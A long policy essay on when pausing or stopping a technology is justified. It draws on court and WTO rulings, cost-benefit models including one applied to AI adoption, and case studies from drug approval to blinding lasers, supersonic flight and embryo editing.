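Pfizer could challenge a published regulation, but Europe's halt on genetically modified crops had no legal text. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products, and seven others promised a strict precautionary approach. Companies kept applying for approval, but officials stopped finishing the reviews.

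In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels rule on trade disputes between governments. According to the US trade representative's account, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the panel found in September 2006 that the EU, despite its denials, had applied a moratorium on approving biotech products from June 1999 until at least August 2003.

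WTO rules require a risk assessment for a measure that protects health. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel classified the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone approvals, so it needed no risk assessment. The EU lost only because it had caused "undue delay", which the panel found for 24 of the 27 products in dispute.

*Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a comment by the law professor Sungjoon Cho, argues that the panel avoided the harder question and gave each side something. The criticism is fair, because a government that never decides on a product has to justify only the delay, not the scientific basis for a refusal.

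The panel was stricter with individual countries. EU law let a member state restrict a crop on its own territory after the EU had approved it, as Howse and Horn explain in *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, and several states had done so. WTO rules allow temporary restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk. But the panel found enough evidence to assess the risks in these cases, so the countries should have based their bans on risk assessments, which they had not done. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* treats this as one of the panel's two main findings.

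The ruling did not end the halt, because the EU had already resumed approvals after adopting its labelling and tracing rules in 2003. A WTO panel cannot cancel a law and can only open the way for the winning country to retaliate, usually with tariffs. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, and a month later it agreed with the EU to suspend the proceedings. In 2015 the EU let its members ban the growing of approved crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, so governments no longer have to claim that the crops are dangerous to ban growing them.

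### One scale of evidence

The WTO panel gave two rulings that belong at different points on the scale, so the four decisions yield five positions. They run from the least evidence of harm to the most:

| What officials stopped | Legal wording | What they had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new approvals of modified crops in Europe | No "undue delay" | Nothing about harm, but a justification for the time taken | Violation |
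| Antibiotics in animal feed | The precautionary principle in the EU treaty | A scientific assessment that goes beyond conjecture | Upheld |
| Approved modified crops in individual countries | Health measures must rest on a risk assessment | A proper assessment, if the evidence allows one | Violation |
| Lead in gasoline | Emissions that "will endanger" health | A significant risk, judged by likelihood and severity | Upheld |
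| Benzene above 1 part per million | Rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces | That a significant risk more likely than not exists | Struck down |

The order is approximate, because the EU and WTO rulings concern whether officials had done a proper assessment, while the American ones concern how large a risk the assessment must find. None of the five required proof that harm was probable. The Clean Air Act's "adverse effect" section is harder to meet than the benzene test because it requires harm that has already occurred. Systems such as drug approval require less of regulators than any of the five, because they put the burden of proof on the developer.

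Small differences in wording greatly changed how much proof the courts required. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the Clean Air Act that required the EPA to make "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence before restricting an additive. The final Act required the agency only to consider the evidence, and Wright took the change to mean that Congress wanted a judgement about risk instead of proof. The workplace law did not specify who had the burden of proof, so Stevens applied the ordinary American rule that whoever proposes a regulation must justify it. He noted that Congress had reversed that burden for some toxic substances and could have done so in this law. A law that let an authority halt an AI project that "endangers" the public would likewise require much less evidence from officials than one that required proof of "harm".

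Wording explains only part of the outcomes, since officials lost cases at both ends of the scale. Courts have been fairly tolerant of weak evidence when officials examined it and explained their reasoning, and much less tolerant when they did not. The EPA won after publishing three successive reviews of the health evidence on lead and asking for comments on its proposals, and the Council won with several studies of resistance to point to. OSHA lost after relying on a presumption, and the countries that banned approved crops lost because they had no adequate assessment.

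### Old laws after the end of deference

American agencies used to have a second advantage in court, because a 1984 decision, *Chevron*, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) notes that federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, including how much power it gives an agency. Judges must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can also leave choices to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain in force.

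The change therefore affects whether an agency may act at all more than how much evidence it needs. Wright gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", which a judge could not do today. But he also concluded from the words themselves that the reading was correct, and he reviewed the evidence separately under a lenient standard that courts still use. A court would probably still uphold the lead rule.

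Officials who apply an old law to a new technology have a harder task. Roberts wrote that an agency's interpretation may still help persuade a court, especially if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. An agency that newly interprets an old law to cover something Congress never imagined has neither advantage. Since 2022 the Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance, and halting a major industry would probably be one.

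The same rule from *Loper Bright* limits agencies that want to lift restrictions, because courts do not defer to a new administration's rereading of a law either. It matters less for funding pauses and for informal pressure of the kind that stopped Libra, which do not depend on a disputed reading of a regulatory law. Officials may therefore turn to methods that courts find harder to review.

### Whether precaution has a limit

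Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. It forbids any activity that might do serious harm, but banning an activity might also do serious harm, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids the ban too. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and blocking genetically modified crops may mean less food for poor people. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give an answer only because people notice some dangers, usually new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

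This is a strong objection to the policy OSHA defended in the benzene case, but a weaker one to the rules in the other cases. The EU court ruled out zero risk as a goal, and Wright tied the permitted response to the size of the danger. Officials can also choose something milder than an immediate, permanent ban. The EPA reduced lead in steps, and the Council described its antibiotic ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

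Before the EPA could ban a fuel additive under the Clean Air Act, it had to find that whatever replaced the additive would not endanger health as much or more. This made the agency consider harm that the ban itself might cause, but only harm to health from the substitute. A broader rule would require officials to consider every serious drawback of stopping a technology, including lost benefits.

Sunstein accepts a graded version too. Where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can put a probability on it, he supports extra precaution if officials also consider what would be lost and what new risks the precaution would create. Farmers lost some growth in their pigs and chickens when the Council banned virginiamycin, so it could act on modest evidence without giving up much. Sunstein's position leaves open the hardest cases, where the technology might itself prevent many deaths.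 Officials then need to estimate what would be lost by stopping it, as well as how likely and severe its harms are.

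## What a mistaken stop costs

Officials deciding whether to stop a technology can mistakenly allow something harmful (a false negative), as European governments did with thalidomide, or mistakenly stop something safe (a false positive). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, caution that real problems rarely divide so neatly, because a substance can be more or less dangerous. The distinction is still useful for comparing the consequences of each mistake.

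The harm from mistakenly stopping a technology is much harder to see than the harm from mistakenly allowing one. Thalidomide left injured children whom doctors could examine and newspapers could photograph. When a drug arrives a year late, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can say which ones, so the number of deaths has to be estimated. The patients' families may never learn that the drug existed. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a useful one.

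### A break-even rule

Suppose a pause gives researchers time to look for a danger. The pause is worth its cost when

p × q × L > d × b

- p is the chance that the technology would do serious harm;
- q is the chance that the pause reveals the danger and averts the harm;
- L is the loss if the harm happens;
- d is the length of the pause in years;
- b is the benefit lost for each year of pause, in the same units as L.

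Suppose a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, a pause has an even chance of averting that loss, and the technology provides a benefit of 8 a year. The expected gain from pausing is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 10. Each year of the pause gives up 8, so a one-year pause is worthwhile but a two-year pause is not. The break-even length is 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25 years.

The answer depends heavily on q, the chance that researchers find the danger and someone then acts in time. If nobody studies the risk during the pause, q is close to zero and almost any pause is too long. With q at 0.05, the gain falls to 1 and the break-even length to about six and a half weeks. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops was meant to last until labelling rules were ready, so it was unlikely to reveal a hazard. LightSquared's permission came with a schedule of tests, which made q high.

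Extending a pause helps only if the extra time raises q. Some studies also produce nothing until they finish. Suppose a study needs two years and then has a 90 percent chance of averting the harm:

| Situation | Length | q | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk studied, results within a year | 1 year | 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Same study, pause extended | 2 years | 0.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Hardly any study | 1 year | 0.05 | 1 | 8 |
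| Two-year study, pause abandoned halfway | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Two-year study, completed | 2 years | 0.9 | 18 | 16 |

Abandoning the two-year study halfway is worse than either finishing it or never starting.

The other numbers are hard to estimate too. Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier's estimates of the risk of a pandemic from altered flu viruses differ so much that, by this rule, Lipsitch might accept a pause of years and Fouchier hardly a day. The benefit lost, b, is often smaller than it looks, because a pause usually delays benefits without destroying them. If a technology is worth 200 in all and people discount the future by 4 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces its value by about 8. But patients who die during that year never get the benefit. And if the only way to avoid the harm is to give up the technology for good, its value has to be subtracted from L.

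### The value of waiting

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why waiting can be right even when a project looks good on average. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered developments that permanently destroy a natural area. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

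An irreversible project with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 80 is worth 10 on average, so a planner who looks only at the average approves it. If waiting a year costs 5 and reveals which outcome is coming, the planner can wait and approve the project only if the news is good. That is worth 45 on average (half of 100, minus 5). Waiting a year, learning nothing and approving anyway would be worth only 5. Economists call the difference of 40 the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

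The planner in this example does not dislike risk. Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about averages. The OECD says this effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the planner could cancel the project as soon as the bad news arrived, they would have little reason to wait.

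The requirement to learn is the easiest to overlook. Hanemann and Fisher (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built anything. That is reasonable for a forest, whose value to later generations becomes clearer by itself, but less so for a drug or software, whose faults often appear only in use. If use is the only way to learn, q is zero during a complete ban, and a small trial may be worth more than waiting.

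*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result extends further beyond simple all-or-nothing choices than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

A stop can also be irreversible. Diem sold its assets and LightSquared went bankrupt, so a later finding that either project was safe would not have restored it. The argument for waiting therefore favours stops that officials can easily reverse, and it weakens as a pause continues and the people who could resume the work leave.

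### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy, with AI as their main example. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster but which may cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, it happens at a random time. Every sector using the new technology then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

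Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output from switching exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance that a disaster is coming, multiplied by the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, and the discounted value of what a stuck sector loses.

Adoption should therefore be gradual, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In their numerical example:

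- the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms;
- a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average;
- the damage is one to five times a sector's output;
- half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back.

On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

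A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, at least after an initial period, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. The opposite holds when the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

I would not take the 60 years literally, because the result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, so when the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, its output 60 years from now counts for almost as much as its output today. These assumptions make the loss from delay very small. The model also treats everyone as one household that lives forever, which leaves out people who would not live to see the benefits.

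The model's most important assumption for a pause on development is that the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman are therefore recommending slow adoption of a technology that laboratories continue to develop. Halting the laboratories would give up the improvement that makes later adoption valuable, and the model does not include that loss.

Like Arrow and Fisher, they assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

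Acemoglu and Lensman argue for regulation on the grounds that companies adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but regulators rarely know enough to set one. A cruder policy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, provided companies in every sector ignore part of the damage.

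### How common false alarms are

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, is the most systematic attempt to count false alarms. Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and there was later at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

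Only four cases qualified. The chapter lists 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as cases where "the jury is still out", including genetically modified crops in general. In another 11, nobody had regulated anything. The remaining 13 involved either other dangers that the critics had ignored or a choice between competing risks.

The four false alarms have little in common. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to do as much damage as it had the year before. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré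 syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

Only the fourth, food irradiation, resembles a preemptive stop. Radiation kills bacteria and insects in food. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and it gave no new approvals until the 1980s. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe at doses up to a set limit. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Shoppers remained wary even after approvals resumed, so the delay itself probably cost much less than that.

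Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and that fear of them should not hold regulators back. The underlying analysis appeared earlier in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), objecting that the analysis labelled many uncertain risks as "real" without evidence of harm. For example, Cox said it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Cox argued that even a risk that does not exist could count as real by these criteria.

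The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, complained in a commentary carried by Cambridge Network that the confidence threshold was subjective and that treating the case of modified crops as undecided was indefensible. The group wrongly said that the chapter also treated the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as undecided. Hansen and Tickner listed the vaccine as an alarm on which no regulator had acted, and reported that large studies had found no link with autism.

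Cox's criticism seems right to me as far as it goes, but the "jury is still out" category matters even more. It includes any case in which scientists cannot rule out harm, and they seldom can. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms, 4 of 32 cases were false alarms, or one in eight, compared with one in 22 in the headline figure. Neither figure is a true false-alarm rate, because the sample consists of cases that critics chose to complain about. Recombinant DNA, perhaps the best-known candidate for a false alarm, is not on the list.

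The chapter also suggests that regulators might raise few false alarms because courts, cost-benefit rules and industry opposition make it hard for them to act on weak evidence. A low false-alarm rate under those conditions doesn't show that the rate would be low in a system where the developer has to prove safety. Drug approval is such a system, and economists have tried for more than fifty years to estimate the harm its mistakes cause.

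### What delayed drugs cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs effective. The number of new drugs with previously unsold ingredients fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To check whether the law was responsible, he built a statistical model of drug introductions before 1962, based mainly on market size, and used it to predict introductions without the law, which came to about 41 a year. A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law reduced introductions. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but about half as many in 1966–71.

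Peltzman tested whether the drugs lost to the 1962 law would have been useless. He reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon useless drugs within about four years, so if the law had kept such drugs out, sales of new drugs from before 1962 should have dropped off faster than sales of later ones, but the difference was small. He concluded that the law saved very little money on ineffective drugs and cost patients $330–400 million a year in good drugs they never got, roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

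That paper left out drug safety, so it estimated the cost of stopping drugs but not the benefit of stopping another thalidomide. It also assumed doctors would discover which drugs worked, but they may not when patients often recover anyway.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) weighs the harm of delaying good drugs against the harm of approving unsafe ones. It estimates that the 1992 fee law, which sped up FDA reviews, saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life through earlier access, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. That upper limit is less certain than it sounds. A later version of the analysis relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and doctors do not report most of them. Estimates of the deaths caused by a single painkiller, Vioxx, are large enough to turn the overall gain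 into a loss.

Regulators can sometimes decide faster without weakening their checks. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports a study of the FDA's "breakthrough" track, which gives companies extra guidance during testing. Drugs on that track were as safe after approval as similar drugs that took the ordinary route, so the longer route seems to have added no safety for them.

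Other estimates come from organisations that want faster approval and tend to choose striking cases. A Manhattan Institute study calculated that releasing the combination treatment for HIV one year earlier would have earned its makers another $4 billion, about a fifth of what the earlier release would have been worth to patients. The study acknowledges that it chose its three drug classes because they were success stories. In 2026, Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* claimed that faster approval would be worth between $10 trillion and $49 trillion. The group had campaigned for faster approval, and Tomas Philipson, who co-wrote the 2005 study, is a senior fellow there.

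CBO (2025), from the budget office of the US Congress, examined a narrower change, in which the FDA took about nine months longer to review each drug. Most of one year's approvals would move into the next year. Longer reviews would also make drugs more expensive to develop, so companies would abandon some, but even in the second decade this would mean about one fewer new drug a year, a 2 percent drop. Peltzman had found that new drugs fell by about 60 percent after a law changed what companies had to prove. Longer reviews seem to do far less damage than a higher standard of evidence.

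An average also hides how much the loss from delay varies between products. Most new drugs resemble existing ones, so patients lose little by waiting, much as shoppers who couldn't buy irradiated chicken could still cook ordinary chicken properly. A few drugs are worth far more. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, found that the rapid approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of that work put the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars for the United States alone. Officials deciding on a pause may not know which kind of technology they are dealing with, so b can be as uncertain as the harm they fear.

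## Why some stops last and others lapse

Abandoning a pause too early can be worse than never starting it, so the value of a stop depends partly on whether it lasts. The voluntary halt on recombinant DNA ended after seven months, while LightSquared's successor still cannot use its towers more than fifteen years after the FCC imposed its GPS condition. Three other stops have each lasted over a decade: a treaty against lasers built to blind people, an American rule against civil supersonic flight over land, and a clause in the American budget that blocks genetic editing of embryos for pregnancy.

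### Lasers built to blind

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Louise Doswald-Beck, who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states interested in such weapons objected and that most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts on the subject between 1989 and 1991. Defenders of the weapons argued that it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them, so one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. Most of the experts at the last meeting wanted a new treaty rule.

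Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers raised the issue at a conference that governments had called to tighten the rules on landmines. Sweden had to press hard to get lasers onto the agenda. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and it won support from the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups. By January 1995, 25 countries backed a ban and only the United States opposed one outright.

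The weapons became harder to dismiss as science fiction that spring, when Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a portable laser that could injure enemy soldiers' eyes and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in favour of a ban. On September 1 Perry announced that the United States would support one. The day before, the Pentagon had approved a contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

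The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Armies therefore kept their lasers for measuring distance, guiding weapons and disabling enemy sensors, even though a laser aimed at a gunsight can blind the person looking through it. The treaty also does not cover accidental blinding or ban making the weapons. The ICRC had wanted to ban deliberate blinding by any means, but several governments refused.

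Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. The United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one, and Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that the weapons had very limited military use. They would also have been cheap to copy. Participants in the ICRC meetings expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, after which those countries' own soldiers would face the same weapons.

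Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written twenty years later, claims that blinding lasers have never been produced or used in armed conflict, even by states outside the treaty. That claim is too strong, since prototypes existed in 1995 and Norinco was offering its laser for sale. The group's 1995 report also quotes an American military intelligence centre that thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. The treaty came early enough to prevent mass production, but it may have come too late to prevent the first injury.

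According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, delegates at the same conference finished the laser protocol but could not agree on stricter landmine rules. Armies already had large numbers of landmines and relied on them. The same governments negotiated both issues in the same weeks, so a plausible reason for the different results is that they had more to lose from restricting landmines, although landmines also raised more complicated questions about which types to ban.

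### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In the early 1960s the US government wanted an American supersonic airliner and needed to know whether people would tolerate the noise. From February to July 1964 military jets flew over Oklahoma City about eight times a day, producing 1,253 booms.

The National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times. Interviewers described their work as a general survey about living in the area and waited for people to mention the booms. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported the results:

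| | First 11 weeks | Next 8 weeks | Last 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of boom, in pounds per square foot | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Seriously annoyed | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely | Over 90% | 81% | 73% |

The share of residents who objected depends on how objection is measured. By the end, more than half were seriously annoyed and about a quarter could not accept the booms, but fewer than 5 percent had phoned to complain. Most people did not know where to complain, and few thought it would help.

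The test probably understated how strongly people in other cities would react, because almost a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation and there were no flights at night. Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms* argues that the FAA chose the city to get the answer it wanted. Over 40 percent of residents thought the booms had damaged their homes, although engineers found no significant damage to the houses they had fitted with instruments. In a commentary printed with Borsky's report, a government official and a university dean asked how large a majority would have to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable to the public, a question no survey could answer.

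Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the country, except for flights it specially authorised. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the ban to surveys about noise. The FAA explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of exposure to sonic booms and pilots could not reliably control where a boom landed. The agency also said in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it kept the special authorisations partly so that a manufacturer could prove this.

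That took about fifty years. Sound travels faster in the warmer air at lower altitudes, so if an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, its shock waves can bend upwards before they reach the ground. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. Boom Supersonic, an American company, achieved it with a small test jet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

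On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as December 3, 2025. The FAA published only a proposal in July 2026 and took comments until August 17. The House had passed a bill with the same aim in March, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, but Senator Budd's office still described it as awaiting enactment. The FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the ban is probably still in force. The order also calls for final noise standards by June 2027.

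The proposal would replace the limit on speed with a limit on noise. No boom could exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, less than a tenth of the average in the mildest phase of the Oklahoma City test. Airliners as loud as those planned in 1964 would therefore remain illegal over land. If the FAA adopts the rule, the ban will have ended roughly as its drafters foresaw, through better technology. But competition with other countries also drove the push for repeal. In *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026), published by his office, the bill's House sponsor, Troy Nehls, argued that it would keep the United States from falling behind "our foreign adversaries".

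### Editing embryos

Ordinary gene therapy changes cells in one patient. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. A mistake would affect people who could not have consented to the editing.

Every year since December 2015, Congress has blocked trials of heritable editing through a clause in the FDA's budget, though no American law makes such editing a crime. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving any application for a trial that involves an embryo with a heritable change. The law treats such an application as never received, so the usual 30-day wait doesn't begin and the trial cannot lawfully start. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reports that the spending bill for 2027 includes the clause again, in Section 734.

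The clause expires with each budget unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee restored it two weeks later with support from both parties, according to *What Rider?* in Biopolitical Times. The publication is run by a group that opposes heritable editing.

The clause also sets no standard of evidence for ending the stop. Because the FDA cannot accept an application, it cannot examine whether editing has become safe. The clause also blocks mitochondrial donation in the United States. This technique replaces faulty genes outside the cell's nucleus with a donor's to keep a mother from passing on a serious disease. Britain licenses it, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births from it.

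The American clause did not apply in other countries. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to avoid infecting a child. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and nobody knew what else they might do. A third edited child was born later. Chinese guidelines had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but breaking them carried no serious penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

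In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive raised about $30 million. It reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, which would avoid FDA oversight. In May the main trade association for gene therapy companies and two scientific societies had called for a ten-year international moratorium. Established companies have a commercial reason to want one, since if embryo editing badly injured a child, it could discredit the ordinary gene therapy they have invested heavily in.

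### The cases side by side

In the table, possible defectors are the parties that could have broken the stop by going ahead or, for Europe's crop halt, by changing their votes. The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026 is too recent to include.

| Case | Legal hook | Possible defectors | Losing side | Substitute | Exit condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Drug licence | One company | One drug maker | Other sedatives | Adequate safety evidence | Held; narrow approval in 1998 |
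| Supersonic flight | Aviation rule | A few aircraft makers and airlines | Weak after 1971 | Ordinary jets | No boom on the ground | Held over 50 years; repeal proposed |
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary, then grants | Dozens of laboratories | Scientists, many of whom agreed | Few | Risks assessed or contained | Halt ended in seven months |
| Ice-minus bacteria | Court order | One research team | Weak | Other frost protection | Proper environmental review | Ended after about three years |
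| Blinding lasers | Treaty | About eight countries | Weak | Other weapons | None | Held since 1995 |
| Modified crops in Europe | Withheld votes | Twelve governments | Seed companies and exporting countries | Ordinary crops | Labelling and tracing rules | Ended in 2004; some national bans followed |
| LightSquared | Spectrum licence | One company | Hedge fund and its lenders | Other networks | Proof that GPS was safe | Held; weaker network approved but unused |
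| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Grants | About 20 projects, plus laboratories with other funders | Divided scientists | Safer strains for some questions | New review policy | Ended after three years |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | Grants | Around 200 awards, plus laboratories with other funders | Most microbiologists | Safer strains for some questions | New policy | Became a partial ban |
| Libra | Pressure on partners | Facebook and some two dozen partners | Very strong | Other stablecoins | None stated | Project ended; pressure later lapsed |
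| Embryo editing | Yearly budget clause | Any capable clinic, mostly abroad | Weak, but growing | Embryo screening | Congress drops the clause | Held in the US; births in China |

### Testing the usual explanations

A single chokepoint makes a stop quick to impose, but whoever controls it can lift the stop just as quickly. Control of a chokepoint seems to explain why one reviewer could keep thalidomide out and one agency could keep LightSquared's towers off. The US government also held a chokepoint over gain-of-function research in 2014, as its main funder, but that pause ended in three years. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without a chokepoint, even though at least eight countries had programmes.

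Incumbents are more promising supporters of a stop if they compete with the technology or operate alongside it. The GPS industry opposed LightSquared for years to protect its equipment. People whose own work would stop are less reliable supporters. Leading biologists called for the recombinant DNA halt, ended it when they felt able to contain the organisms, and then lobbied against a law. By contrast, officials imposed the 2025 gain-of-function suspension over microbiologists' objections, and part of it has become permanent.

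Expert agreement doesn't explain well why some stops last either. Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's experiment, but their agreement had not prevented it. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops lasted about five years, even though experts did not agree that the crops were dangerous. If experts support a stop because of the evidence, it should end when the evidence changes, as the recombinant DNA rules gradually did. A stop that ends early for this reason may be a success.

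A stop can last without public fear. Most governments had hardly heard of blinding lasers, and few people followed the dispute over GPS receivers. Fear doesn't guarantee a lasting stop either. Cambridge residents worried enough about recombinant DNA to stop some of the work for several months, but the city then allowed it. Fear had more effect in Europe, where politicians could gain votes by opposing modified crops. Fear can also depend heavily on belief. In the Oklahoma City interviews, only 57 percent of the least sympathetic residents could accept the booms by the end, compared with 92 percent of the most sympathetic.

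Weak demand could explain why all three stops in this section lasted. Armies saw little use for blinding lasers, airlines could fly ordinary jets, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. But regulators also stopped thalidomide, which Merrell expected to sell widely, and LightSquared and Libra, whose backers spent heavily. The stops on frost-proof bacteria and altered flu viruses ended even though there was little commercial demand for either. A stop can also weaken demand. Few airlines would order a supersonic jet that could not cross the United States at full speed, so poor sales in those decades do not show that demand would have been weak without the restriction.

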